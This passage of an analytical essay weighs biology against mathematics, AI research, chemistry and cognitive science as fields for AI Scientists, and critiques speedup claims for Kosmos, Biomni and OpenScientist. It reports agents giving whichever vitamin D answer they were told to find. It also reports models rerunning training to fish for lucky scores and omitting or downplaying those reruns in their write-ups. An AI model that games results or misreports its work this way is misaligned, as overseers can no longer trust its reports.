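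AI could also make the crowding worse. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%. These are correlations, and AI users may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Still, a model trained on thousands of papers about one gene and three about another could easily favor the well-studied gene, as human scientists do.

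The reply is that people can tell software to cover everything. White and Rodriques told Duoto about WikiCrow, a FutureHouse system that wrote an article on each of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for a protein. This took 100,000 runs of FutureHouse's literature agent. No group of biologists would want that job. But an article about a gene nobody has studied can't contain much information, and the next step is an experiment.

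A more basic objection is that reasoning may not stay scarce for long. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the hard part will then be choosing what to simulate and test. Google DeepMind likewise writes that most scientists have plenty of ideas but struggle to know which to pursue. The effort argument is therefore most convincing where the data already exist. An AI Scientist could sensibly start with the thousands of flagged genes that nobody followed up, comparing them with other public data before anyone paid for a new experiment.

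### Language, and what biologists leave out

Rodriques also argues that language models suit biology because people record its findings in prose. Other developers train models on DNA or protein sequences, he told Winn, but "discoveries aren't represented in DNA or proteins." The idea came from his doctoral research on the brain. He suspected that even if scientists had published everything needed to explain how the brain works, nobody would know, because nobody could read it all and put it together.

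Co-Scientist's answer about phage tails is some of the best evidence for this, since it combined published findings that specialists had not connected. But chemists and economists also publish papers, so the argument supports using language models in science generally, and gives much less reason to begin with biology.

The strongest objection is that published text is a biased sample of what scientists have found. Codon's *AI for Science*, an essay from early 2023, describes a study of 221 survey experiments in social science. Journals published 20% of the experiments that found nothing, compared with 62% of those with strong results.

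Suppose biology had the same rates, and 100 laboratories tested a drug that does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would get a positive result by chance. Journals would publish about three of those five and 19 of the 95 negative results, so 14% of the published studies would favour the drug, compared with 5% of all the studies run. Even a model that read every paper perfectly would be misled. The bias may well be stronger in practice, because many laboratories never write up a failed experiment.

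Models can learn a lot from failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 chemistry study in which a model trained on unpublished failed reactions outperformed experienced chemists at choosing experiments. They also argue that papers leave out the abandoned attempts that led to them, so a model that learns from papers gets few examples of when to give up on an idea.

Other problems concern the text itself. *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that papers present evidence as a narrative, which makes the evidence hard for software to extract and reuse. Some references don't exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rate for the first seven weeks of the year, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. An agent can check fairly easily whether a cited paper exists, but noticing an experiment that nobody reported is much harder.

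Rodriques accepts part of this objection. He told Duoto that developers need recordings of how scientists work and talk but have almost none. A laboratory that logs every failed run could supply some of what is missing, which is a good reason for FutureHouse to have its own lab.

### Ignorance

Rodriques called biology "the most unknown science" and therefore a fair test of reasoning rather than memory. He also told Freethink that biology probably has the most left to discover and the most information to combine.

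This seems to conflict with the language argument, which assumes that the literature contains what a model needs. Both can be true if the literature contains the evidence for a discovery but not the conclusion, though not if the discovery contradicts the literature. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal pattern that was impossible according to textbooks and received a Nobel Prize 29 years later. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. This is speculation, but many human experts rejected the observation too.

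If nobody knows the answer to a question, researchers can't score an AI's prediction until someone does the experiment. Pooled screens partly solve this problem. Researchers could ask an AI to predict the effect of turning down each of 10,000 genes, then run the screen and score every prediction at once. They should use a type of cell that hasn't been screened before, because otherwise the AI could copy many answers from published screens.

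Asking questions about biology doesn't rule out memorisation, as Zhang and Li showed by removing the data. Other fields can also provide new questions. According to Google DeepMind, mathematicians kept ten research problems unpublished for a challenge in February 2026, and its Aletheia system solved six of them within a week. ARIA similarly used invented worlds. Biology is therefore one of several good sources of unfamiliar problems, though it is often slow.

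### Would an AI Scientist help to align AI?

Rodriques's claim that building an AI Scientist is a key step towards better-aligned general AI goes well beyond biology. An aligned AI is one whose goals and behaviour match what people want. Since he gave no argument for the claim, one has to reconstruct it. It would need at least three steps:

1. Doing research teaches a system to change its mind when the evidence goes against it.
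2. The system keeps this habit outside science.
3. A system with more accurate beliefs also has better goals, or at least is more honest about what it knows.

The third step is the weakest, because better reasoning would make an AI more capable of pursuing its goals whether or not they were good. A burglar can have beliefs about locks as accurate as a locksmith's. The case for honesty is more plausible, because science, when it works well, rewards people for admitting that a favourite idea has failed.

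Current agents don't reliably do even the first step. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied seldom revised a belief when evidence contradicted it. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods.

The first agent found that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, on a scale that runs to 27. The p-value was 0.0006, but the effect is tiny. The second agent's estimate was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06 points for the same increase. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the two analyses barely conflict. Both agents should have reported that any link is very small, but each gave the answer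 it had been told to find.

One common alignment method may even make models worse at science. Developers often train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and Bisht and colleagues argue that this pushes hypotheses towards the consensus. In their experiment, 12 leading models from four providers produced similar hypotheses, but shared training data could also explain the similarity.

None of this rules out Rodriques's claim. A fair test would train one copy of a model on research tasks that reward revising its conclusions and another on equally difficult tasks that don't, then compare their honesty on unrelated subjects. Until someone finds a difference, the claim remains speculative. An AI Scientist might also help people do alignment research, but that separate argument would favour starting with AI research instead of biology.

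### Noisy data, tacit skill and slow feedback

The remaining arguments are about whether biology is a good subject to automate. Its data are often unreliable. Codon reports that other scientists can replicate fewer than half of high-profile papers in cancer biology. Laboratories in Boston and Berkeley took a year to work out why the same protocol gave them different results. An AI Scientist that learns from such papers will build on some false findings, and its own experiments will vary in the same way.

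Rodriques told Freethink that results fail to replicate either because something went wrong in the lab or because someone analysed the data badly. He expects AI to fix bad analysis first. He told Duoto that an agent could run 100 reasonable analyses and report the whole range of results, so that nobody could present only the most flattering one. This would have shown that the vitamin D agents' results were two points in a wide distribution. It would not help if the samples were contaminated, and Rodriques agrees that lab errors require more automation and quality control.

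Some bench errors are hard to find even for experts. Duoto mentions that a broken gasket in Rodriques's laboratory once leaked a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results without the team knowing. Finding such a fault takes tacit skill. Google DeepMind suggests that scientists write down more of their know-how in "skills", short instruction files for agents. This should help with routine tasks. After someone has discovered a leaking gasket, for example, scientists can add a check for it to the file. But Bisht and colleagues argue that experienced scientists often recognise a suspicious result without being able to explain how, so they cannot write that knowledge in a file.

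Slow feedback is probably the most serious problem for a system that learns by trial and error. A coding agent can run a program, see that it fails and try again within a minute. As Fa and Culjak point out, each failed test rules something out, while reanalysing the same biological data often only produces more plausible stories. In the main screen by Replogle and colleagues, the cells grew for eight days, so a laboratory could fit only about 45 such rounds into a year even if everything else were instantaneous. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months and some diseases appear only as the animals age.

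Pooling increases throughput but doesn't shorten cycle time. A biological AI Scientist is therefore better off running large, carefully chosen batches than testing quick guesses, and it gets far less practice at revising its ideas than a coding agent does.

Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei, who lists the main obstacles to applying intelligence to biology as data, the speed of the physical world and intrinsic complexity. He is still very optimistic, and Blekhman quotes his prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. These views are compatible because a field can be difficult to automate and still be the most worthwhile one to try.

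*AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) rates the feasibility of automation as high for chemical data and medium for biological data. A compound keeps the same structure, whereas a cell line changes over time, and results vary within and between laboratories. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they fit the other evidence. Biology is probably not the easiest science to automate, though it may well matter most.

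Developers can reduce the difficulty by choosing parts of biology that give quick, clear results, such as yeast growth, protein binding or the analysis of existing data. Most systems described so far do this. But developers may end up working on whatever is easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what they can and treat the rest as unimportant. If quick assays don't predict what happens in patients, a system that excels at them provides little of the benefit that justified choosing biology.

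### Misuse

Rodriques acknowledged to Duoto that the ability to manipulate biology to cure disease could also be used to create dangerous things. In 2023 he promised that FutureHouse would accelerate science without "sacrificing safety or empowering bad actors", and argued that a non-profit was unusually free to put responsible use first. That argument is weaker now that Edison Scientific sells the agents and has customers to satisfy, though Edison may be just as careful.

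Rodriques told Freethink in 2024 that FutureHouse checks whether its models are dangerous before releasing them. He added that, in the short term, anyone who wanted to do harm would still need a good laboratory. This is an obstacle for most people, but not for scientists who already have one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have had either medical or harmful uses. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. The company could not determine whether the purpose was legitimate and chose to err on the side of caution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

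Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, or that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. It withheld the names of the institutions and the details of the research, so outsiders can't judge how well it distinguished acceptable work from dangerous work. Research on how a disease spreads can look much the same whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon, so the cases are better evidence that intent is hard to establish than that anyone was planning a weapon.

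Anthropic classes biological misuse as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and notes that every safety framework from a leading AI laboratory mentions it. A small chance of catastrophe can justify strong precautions, but those precautions also affect legitimate research. Anthropic restricts its newer models on a wide range of biological questions that could serve good or bad ends. Such a model may refuse part of the work of an AI Scientist for biology, a disadvantage that most of mathematics doesn't share.

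Anthropic concludes that the safest way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on the person and the institution. This is sensible, because a question alone often doesn't reveal who is asking or why. But it is hard to reconcile with Rodriques's hope of giving many more people access to science. A talented student outside a well-known institution is one of the people he wanted to reach, and would probably find it hardest to get approval.

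## Other places to begin: mathematics, AI research, chemistry and the study of mind

Other fields may be easier to automate than biology. Mathematicians, for example, seldom have to worry that a result will help someone make a weapon. More important measures for comparing fields are the cost of checking a result, the time one pass of the research loop takes, the share of the loop that software can run, and the value of success.

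| Field | Cost of checking a result | Time per loop | Share software can run | Value of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High, and one test rarely settles a question | Days to years | Most of the reading and analysis, little of the bench work | Very high if results reach patients |
| Mathematics | Almost nothing for a proof in a formal language, otherwise a lot of expert time | Often hours | Nearly all, once someone has posed the problem | Mostly indirect |
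| AI research | Low for a small experiment, very high for a large training run | Minutes to months | Nearly all | Potentially enormous, with serious risks |
| Chemistry and materials | Moderate for a property, higher for a claim to have made something new | Minutes to days | Nearly all, within a set domain | High for some products |
| Cognitive science | Low for online tasks | Probably hours to days | Nearly all, for online tasks | Uncertain |

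These are rough judgements about typical projects. Biology's strength is the value of better treatments, but it does worst on the first three measures. Its experiments need reagents, controls and repeats. A research loop takes days for yeast and years for some diseases of old age, and people still do most of the bench work.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement is nine lines long, so someone who wants to know whether the result is true can read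 those lines instead of the whole proof.

That proof was part of a release covering 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave to an unreleased model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of the problems attempted. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000.

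Failing on 94% of problems is acceptable when a program can pick out the successes, but only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), and within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Checking therefore takes little effort only after a person or a model has translated the proof into formal language.

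Software also ran most of the loop. OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in 1992–2025 combined. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all, on 20 November.

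The value of this is harder to judge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. One result is a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He expects practical uses to follow if mathematicians absorb the new ideas. Absorbing them would take time, even if the proofs took three hours.

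### Why mass generation works less well in biology

In mathematics and programming, a system can generate a huge number of candidates and keep the best. Zitnik attributes the success of this method to checks that cost almost nothing and often give an answer immediately. A biomedical test, by contrast, is slow and expensive, and its result only partly settles the question.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is right. A mathematical system can write 1,000 formal proofs, run the checker on all of them and keep the one that passes. A biologist might instead have a $2,000 test that detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time. If the laboratory tests all 1,000 proposals and then retests whatever passes, with independent errors each time, it can expect these numbers:

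| Round | Tests | False proposals still passing | True proposals still passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 101 | 10.0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.51 |

After three rounds, the laboratory has spent about $2.2 million. There is a roughly even chance that it has rejected the right answer, and about one wrong answer still looks right. These estimates are optimistic, because a proposal can pass every test in cells and then fail in patients.

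If one proposal in ten were right, the laboratory could start with ten tests and would expect about one false positive. Choosing proposals well therefore matters much more in biology than generating many. Pooled screens make each test far cheaper, but only for questions that fit the screen.

### AI research

An experiment in AI research is mostly a program, so an agent can change how a model learns, train it and measure its score without a robot. King describes how the 2024 version of Sakana's system, The AI Scientist, went from an idea to code, analysis, a manuscript and a simulated peer review. A 2026 paper reports that the system has since made several passes through this process in parallel, dropping the weaker attempts at each stage, and that one of the resulting papers passed human review. One accepted paper doesn't show how often the system finds something useful.

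A harder test is whether agents can match a good human idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips. The models had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

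GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training Sol's method caused and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Claude Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

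Such fishing can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A computer can easily calculate each score, but someone still has to find out how many runs were done to get it. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit.

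Lack of ideas wasn't the only problem, since newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and still fell short of its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

Agents do better when people have already chosen what to improve. According to Owen and Bye, agents can write software for AI research, create datasets and raise a score that people have defined.

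AI already seems to speed up research that people direct. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the uncertainties:

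- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.
- METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute does not explain it.
- Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Still, METR found a company improving its products faster, which is more relevant to the value of automation than an accepted paper.

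Automating AI research could be enormously valuable because a better AI model can help build the next one and improve AI Scientists in every other field. But many people, including some at the leading laboratories, think that self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

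### Chemistry and materials

Chemists and materials scientists closed the loop with robots before language models could help. King traces modern self-driving laboratories to Eve, the drug-screening robot. Xu and colleagues describe several later systems that show what such laboratories do well:

- ARES grew carbon nanotubes, analysed each experiment and learned which conditions produced a chosen growth rate.
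- The Artificial Chemist mixed chemicals in a continuous flow and tuned quantum dots, which are tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size and composition.
- An X-ray laboratory mapped the structures that a self-organising polymer forms under different conditions, without direct human intervention.

In each case, people chose the material, the measurement and the settings the software could vary. The software could then run nearly the whole loop.

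Language models have made the instructions more flexible. Coscientist, a 2023 system unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, designed and performed chemical experiments by searching the web and technical documentation, writing code and using automated equipment. This flexibility widens the range of tasks a laboratory can attempt but doesn't make the measurements more reliable.

Finding good settings is also different from making a discovery. A system may find the temperature that gives the fastest growth without showing why it does, and the recipe may fail on different equipment. Researchers who claim to have made a new material need further analysis to establish what it is, as the dispute over the A-Lab's materials illustrates.

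Xu and colleagues point out that using a single score to guide the search can mislead it. A low yield may mean that the recipe was bad, or that the apparatus carried out a good recipe badly. The yield alone doesn't show which, so software that receives nothing else may abandon the best recipe because of a blocked valve. They would judge automated laboratories by the strength of the evidence for their claims instead of by "a single acceleration factor". By that standard, a robot that follows a fixed script and takes excellent measurements can rate higher than a more autonomous one.

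### The study of mind

Cognitive scientists study how people perceive, reason and decide, and they often write their theories as computer programs. Many of their experiments are short online tasks, so an agent can recruit participants through a website and collect new data without handling any lab equipment.

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built a system called Auto-Psych that does this. It starts with several theories from the literature and then repeats these steps:

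1. It chooses the questions that best distinguish between the current theories.
2. It builds an online experiment from a template and recruits participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies.
3. A critic agent looks for patterns in the answers that the best theory fails to predict.
4. A theorist agent writes new theories to account for those patterns, and the system keeps the ones that predict best.

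For step 1, the system calculates how much it expects to learn from each question. With two equally likely theories that predict a "yes" with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected information is

$$I=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $H(x)=-x\log_2x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures uncertainty in bits. If the theories predict 90% and 30%, one answer gives about 0.30 bits. If they predict 80% and 75%, it gives about 0.003 bits, so the first question is roughly a hundred times as informative. But this works only for theories already on the list. If all of them are wrong, the most informative questions may miss what a better theory would need to explain, and Prystawski and colleagues cite simulations in which random questions sometimes did better.

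They tried the system on three classic tasks:

| Task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two series of coin flips looks more random | 359 participants in nine new experiments | All three runs found a theory that fitted better than the four published ones |
| Work out which object a speaker means | 1,659 participants in nine new experiments, then 1,108 in a follow-up | Two of three new theories beat the best earlier one in the follow-up |
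| Decide whether a number belongs with some examples | Part of an existing set of 272,700 responses | The new theories predicted unseen responses better than three published ones |

The follow-up is the strongest evidence. Prystawski and colleagues specified the main comparison in advance and used new participants, so the system could not have fitted its theories to their answers. The "best earlier" theory was also a strong baseline, because Auto-Psych had developed it from data in five published studies.

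People still chose the tasks, supplied the starting theories and templates, and obtained ethical approval. Because of an error in one template, participants in the coin-flip experiments saw the questions in a fixed order instead of a random one.

A larger problem is that prediction is easier to check than understanding. The winning coin-flip theory has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each participant, while the most complex published theory had seven in total. Removing a few parts of the new theory made little difference to its accuracy, but removing more soon reduced it. Prystawski and colleagues concede that such theories may not give psychologists a satisfying explanation. They hope that a better understanding of the mind will improve education and clinical treatment, but predicting guesses about coin flips is still far from achieving either.

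### Should biology wait?

The argument for starting with mathematics or AI research is that an AI Scientist could practise where mistakes do little harm, and biologists could then use the improved system. Biologists already have some of this benefit. General-purpose models, which companies did not develop mainly for biology, now design protein binders and complete long analyses of biological data. A biology laboratory can get such improvements by switching models, without doing any AI research itself.

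Skill at problems whose answers are easy to check may not transfer to experiments. Laboratory samples can be contaminated, which cannot happen in a proof, and reasoning cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made. Even in AI research, where experiments are only code, agents mistook random variation for progress or misreported it as progress. Biology has more random variation, and its experiments cost far more to repeat. To test whether the skill transfers, researchers could give a model extra training in mathematics and code, then compare how well it and the original model judge which noisy laboratory results to believe.

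Waiting also uses up time that a laboratory could spend on experiments. Suppose a project needs five years of computer work followed by five years of experiments. If waiting two years makes the computer work five times as fast, the project finishes after eight years instead of ten. But with the same wait and speedup, a project that needs two years of computer work and eight of experiments finishes after 10.4 years instead of ten. It would usually be better to start collecting data now and upgrade the AI along the way.

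This is a reasonable defence of FutureHouse's choice. Large AI companies were going to improve their models at mathematics and programming anyway, while a small non-profit with a wet lab could build experience and collect data that those companies lacked. But the defence depends on FutureHouse doing experiments. A biology group that only analysed public data would have much less to gain from starting early.

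Since 2023, automation has advanced furthest where software can do the work and check the result. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. A large number of results followed that autumn. In AI research, agents can do a lot of the engineering, but no one has yet shown that they can reliably produce a new method alone. Cognitive science has at least one system that gathers its own data. In biology, agents analyse data and design proteins very well, but people or specialised robots still have to do the experiments.

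Self-driving laboratories are a partial exception, since robots were running narrow physical experiments in closed loops long before 2023. Commercial incentives may also partly explain the order, because the companies with the strongest models have good reasons to work on code and AI research. But mathematics moved first despite having little immediate commercial value, which suggests that the ease of checking results mattered more than their value.

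## Measuring a speedup: what "ten times" and "a hundred times" refer to

How much faster AI makes science depends on what one measures. People use "speedup" for at least four quantities: throughput (which Rodriques's "10x or 100x" refers to), the time for a single task such as analysing a dataset, cycle time (for a simple project, the length of the whole project), and the number of useful discoveries per year. The last is what most people want from science, and it is the hardest to measure.

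Suppose a biologist's projects each take 70 working days of experiments and ten of analysis. In a year of 240 working days, the biologist finishes three projects, and one of them leads to a useful discovery. The biologist then gets 30 agents that can each do an analysis in a day, and has all of them analyse every dataset in different ways.

| | Before | With 30 agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
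| Analyses per year | 3 | 101 | 34-fold |
| Time for one analysis | 10 days | 1 day | 10-fold |
| Cycle time | 80 days | 71 days | 1.13-fold |
| Useful discoveries per year | 1 | 1.13, if the extra analyses find nothing new | 1.13-fold |

With 300 agents, throughput would rise 338-fold, but a project would still take 71 days, because the agents work in parallel and the cells grow no faster. Throughput is therefore the easiest of these numbers to increase. In *Biomni*, a preprint about a research agent from Stanford, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look forward to a virtual scientist that manages thousands of tasks at once.

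The extra analyses may still be useful, since one might find what the others missed. The biologist could also start several projects at once, which would produce more discoveries per year without finishing any project sooner. But the laboratory would need the staff and equipment to run them, and somebody would have to check the results.

The share of time spent on each stage varies between real projects. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) includes timelines from experts. In one, experiments took 34% of the project and data analysis 22%. In another, they took 33% and 11%. Instant data analysis would therefore shorten the first project by 22% and the second by 11%.

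### Six months of work in a day

The best-known speedup claim is that Kosmos, Edison's system for analysing datasets, does six months of work in a day. This figure began as an average of estimates from seven scientists. FutureHouse states it as fact on its website, and adds that one researcher with the AI Scientist can do what previously took a whole team.

The seven were early users of Kosmos who supplied research objectives. Edison ran the system for them, then asked how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues report an average answer of 6.14 months for runs of 20 cycles, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. With only seven answers, the average among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.8 to 8.4 months.

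The users probably had some interest in the result. Mitchener and colleagues do not name the seven, but they credit ten of the paper's authors with evaluating Kosmos's output. One of those ten works at Edison, and four others supplied data for the case studies. Even an honest scientist who has just received an exciting report, and will be an author of the paper announcing it, may easily overestimate how much work it replaced. The error could also go the other way, because people often underestimate how long their own projects will take.

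Edison also asked about shorter runs, this time with blinded evaluation. The estimated human time roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, and the developers describe this growth as linear. But a straight line through those two points would make a run of zero cycles worth about two months of work. The first few cycles may find the easiest results, or the answers may partly reflect a general impression that Kosmos saves months.

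Rodriques and Hinks write that they were very sceptical of the figure at first, and they call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect". They defend the figure with two other estimates.

One estimate counts the 1,500 papers and 166 data analyses in an average run. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, and works 174 hours a month:

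$$\frac{1{,}500\times0.25+166\times2}{174}=\frac{707}{174}\approx4.1\text{ months}$$

This formula measures how much Kosmos did. If a less efficient system read 3,000 papers to reach the same conclusion, the formula would give a higher estimate of the human work involved. An expert also knows which papers to skip. If an expert could have reached the same findings with 150 papers and half as many analyses, the total would fall to about 204 hours, or 1.2 months. The two-hour figure is also an assumption. Rodriques and Hinks chose it to match METR's estimates of the length of software tasks an agent could handle, and did not time biologists.

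The other estimate comes from the three findings that people had made before Kosmos did. Rodriques and Hinks say the original work took about four months in each case. This is the best of the three estimates because it is based on work people actually did, but they acknowledge that they don't know how much of those four months the scientists spent on the finding. Kosmos also had the advantage of a dataset already known to contain something worth finding.

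A Kosmos run may well replace months of analysis, and the evidence seems to support four months about as well as six. Neither figure comes from timing people and Kosmos on the same new problem.

### Adding the time for checking

Six months is about 130 working days, so doing that work in one day is a 130-fold speedup. But about a fifth of the statements in the resulting reports are likely to be wrong, so an expert has to check them. If the expert spends ten further days on the 75 to 100 claims from a typical run, that allows roughly 50 to 65 minutes per claim. The speedup is then

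$$\frac{130}{1+10}\approx12$$

Adding this time to Kosmos's total is fair, because the scientists' six months presumably included checking their own work. The speedup also depends on how many runs the scientist needs, since even Kosmos's developers often repeat a run.

| Assumptions | Human-only time | Time with Kosmos | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no checking | 130 days | 1 day | 130-fold |
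| One run, ten days of checking | 130 days | 11 days | 12-fold |
| The same, with the 4.1-month estimate | 89 days | 11 days | 8-fold |
| Three runs on the same day, ten days of checking for each | 130 days | 31 days | 4-fold |

"Ten times" and "a hundred times" can therefore describe the same run, depending on whether you count the time spent checking. A 12-fold speedup would still be very useful, especially at the launch price of $200 a run, but it applies only to the analysis, not to the experiments before and after it.

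Ghareeb and colleagues estimate that FutureHouse's Robin reduced the cognitive labour in one discovery cycle from 872–937 hours to less than two, a speedup of more than 430-fold. This estimate excludes the bench work, which people still did at the usual speed.

### Biomni: 40 minutes against 60 hours

Comparisons with experts on particular tasks may be better evidence, because they can cover the quality of the work as well as the time it takes. Biomni, the Stanford agent, reads papers, writes code and uses a large collection of biomedical tools and databases. Its developers published it in *Science* in July 2026 after testing it on more than 400 research tasks. According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), it matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying the genes behind diseases and finding new uses for existing drugs, and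 it cut the time for analyses from hours to minutes.

These tasks are narrower than they sound. In the preprint's version of the drug task, for example, Huang and colleagues gave the agent a rare disease and a list of candidate drugs and asked it to pick the best match. This is useful, but researchers spend most of their time in a real project on other work. On two sets of questions about databases and genetic sequences, Biomni scored 74.4% and 81.9%, close to the experts' 74.7% and 78.8%. These scores measure accuracy, not how much time a scientist would save.

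The most specific time comes from a case study in which a researcher gave Biomni more than 450 files of glucose and temperature readings from wearable sensors and asked it to look for interesting patterns. Biomni finished in 40 minutes. Jure Leskovec, the senior author, estimates in Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) that a person would have needed at least 60 hours, which makes the speedup at least 90-fold. His co-author Kexin Huang now heads a startup that is bringing the technology to market, so the developers have a commercial reason to prefer a large number.

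The quality of those 40 minutes also matters. Biomni reported that people's temperature rose after meals by 2.19°C on average, and by as much as 15.56°C. A rise of 15.56°C in core body temperature would be fatal. The sensor had probably slipped off, or was measuring skin that someone had just covered with a blanket. A careful analyst would find and remove such readings, and then check whether the average rise survived. Even one eight-hour day of checking would reduce the speedup from 90-fold to about 7-fold:

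$$\frac{60}{0.67+8}\approx6.9$$

Biomni also designed a cloning protocol that worked on the first attempt when researchers followed it exactly. This is good evidence that its plans can work, but it was a single demonstration, and we can't tell from its success how much sooner the researchers finished.

### OpenScientist and its ten runs

OpenScientist is a free, open-source agent that analyses biomedical data in a loop, usually ten times per run, for less than $10. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent completed in minutes what would otherwise take "weeks to months". This is again an estimate by scientists in the relevant fields. It is not fully independent of the Kosmos estimate, because Kaleigh Roberts also evaluated Kosmos's output and the two papers share several other authors.

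The most informative case concerned blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. Roberts and colleagues gave OpenScientist data on 325 people and the original grant proposal, which set out the planned analyses. OpenScientist had to find which blood measurement best predicted whether a brain scan would show amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the disease. It picked the same measurement as an independent human analysis. Scripps AI Enablement reports that this took 40 minutes, compared with several weeks for the human scientists. If "several weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, the speedup is 180-fold.

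Roberts and colleagues ran the analysis ten times, correcting the instructions and the data as they went. OpenScientist had treated blank cells as zeros, so it counted people who had never had a scan as free of amyloid. It had also counted duplicate records as separate people and used a threshold from the literature instead of the study's own. The researchers fixed these problems and verified every script.

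They did not report how long this took. Suppose each run took 40 minutes, a scientist spent two hours after each one finding and fixing problems, and the final verification took a day. The total would be about 35 hours, and the speedup would be 3.5-fold instead of 180-fold. The next similar study could reuse the corrected instructions, so its speedup might be much larger. But people had already analysed these data correctly, which presumably made the mistakes easier to notice than they would be with a new question, where there is no known answer to compare with.

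The savings also varied between cases. For a study of damaged neurons, Roberts and colleagues estimated that OpenScientist's work would have taken an expert several days, well short of "weeks to months". In another test, they shuffled the labels in a cancer dataset to remove the real signal, and some hypotheses still appeared to have support. A laboratory that followed up on such results could easily lose more time than the quick analysis had saved.

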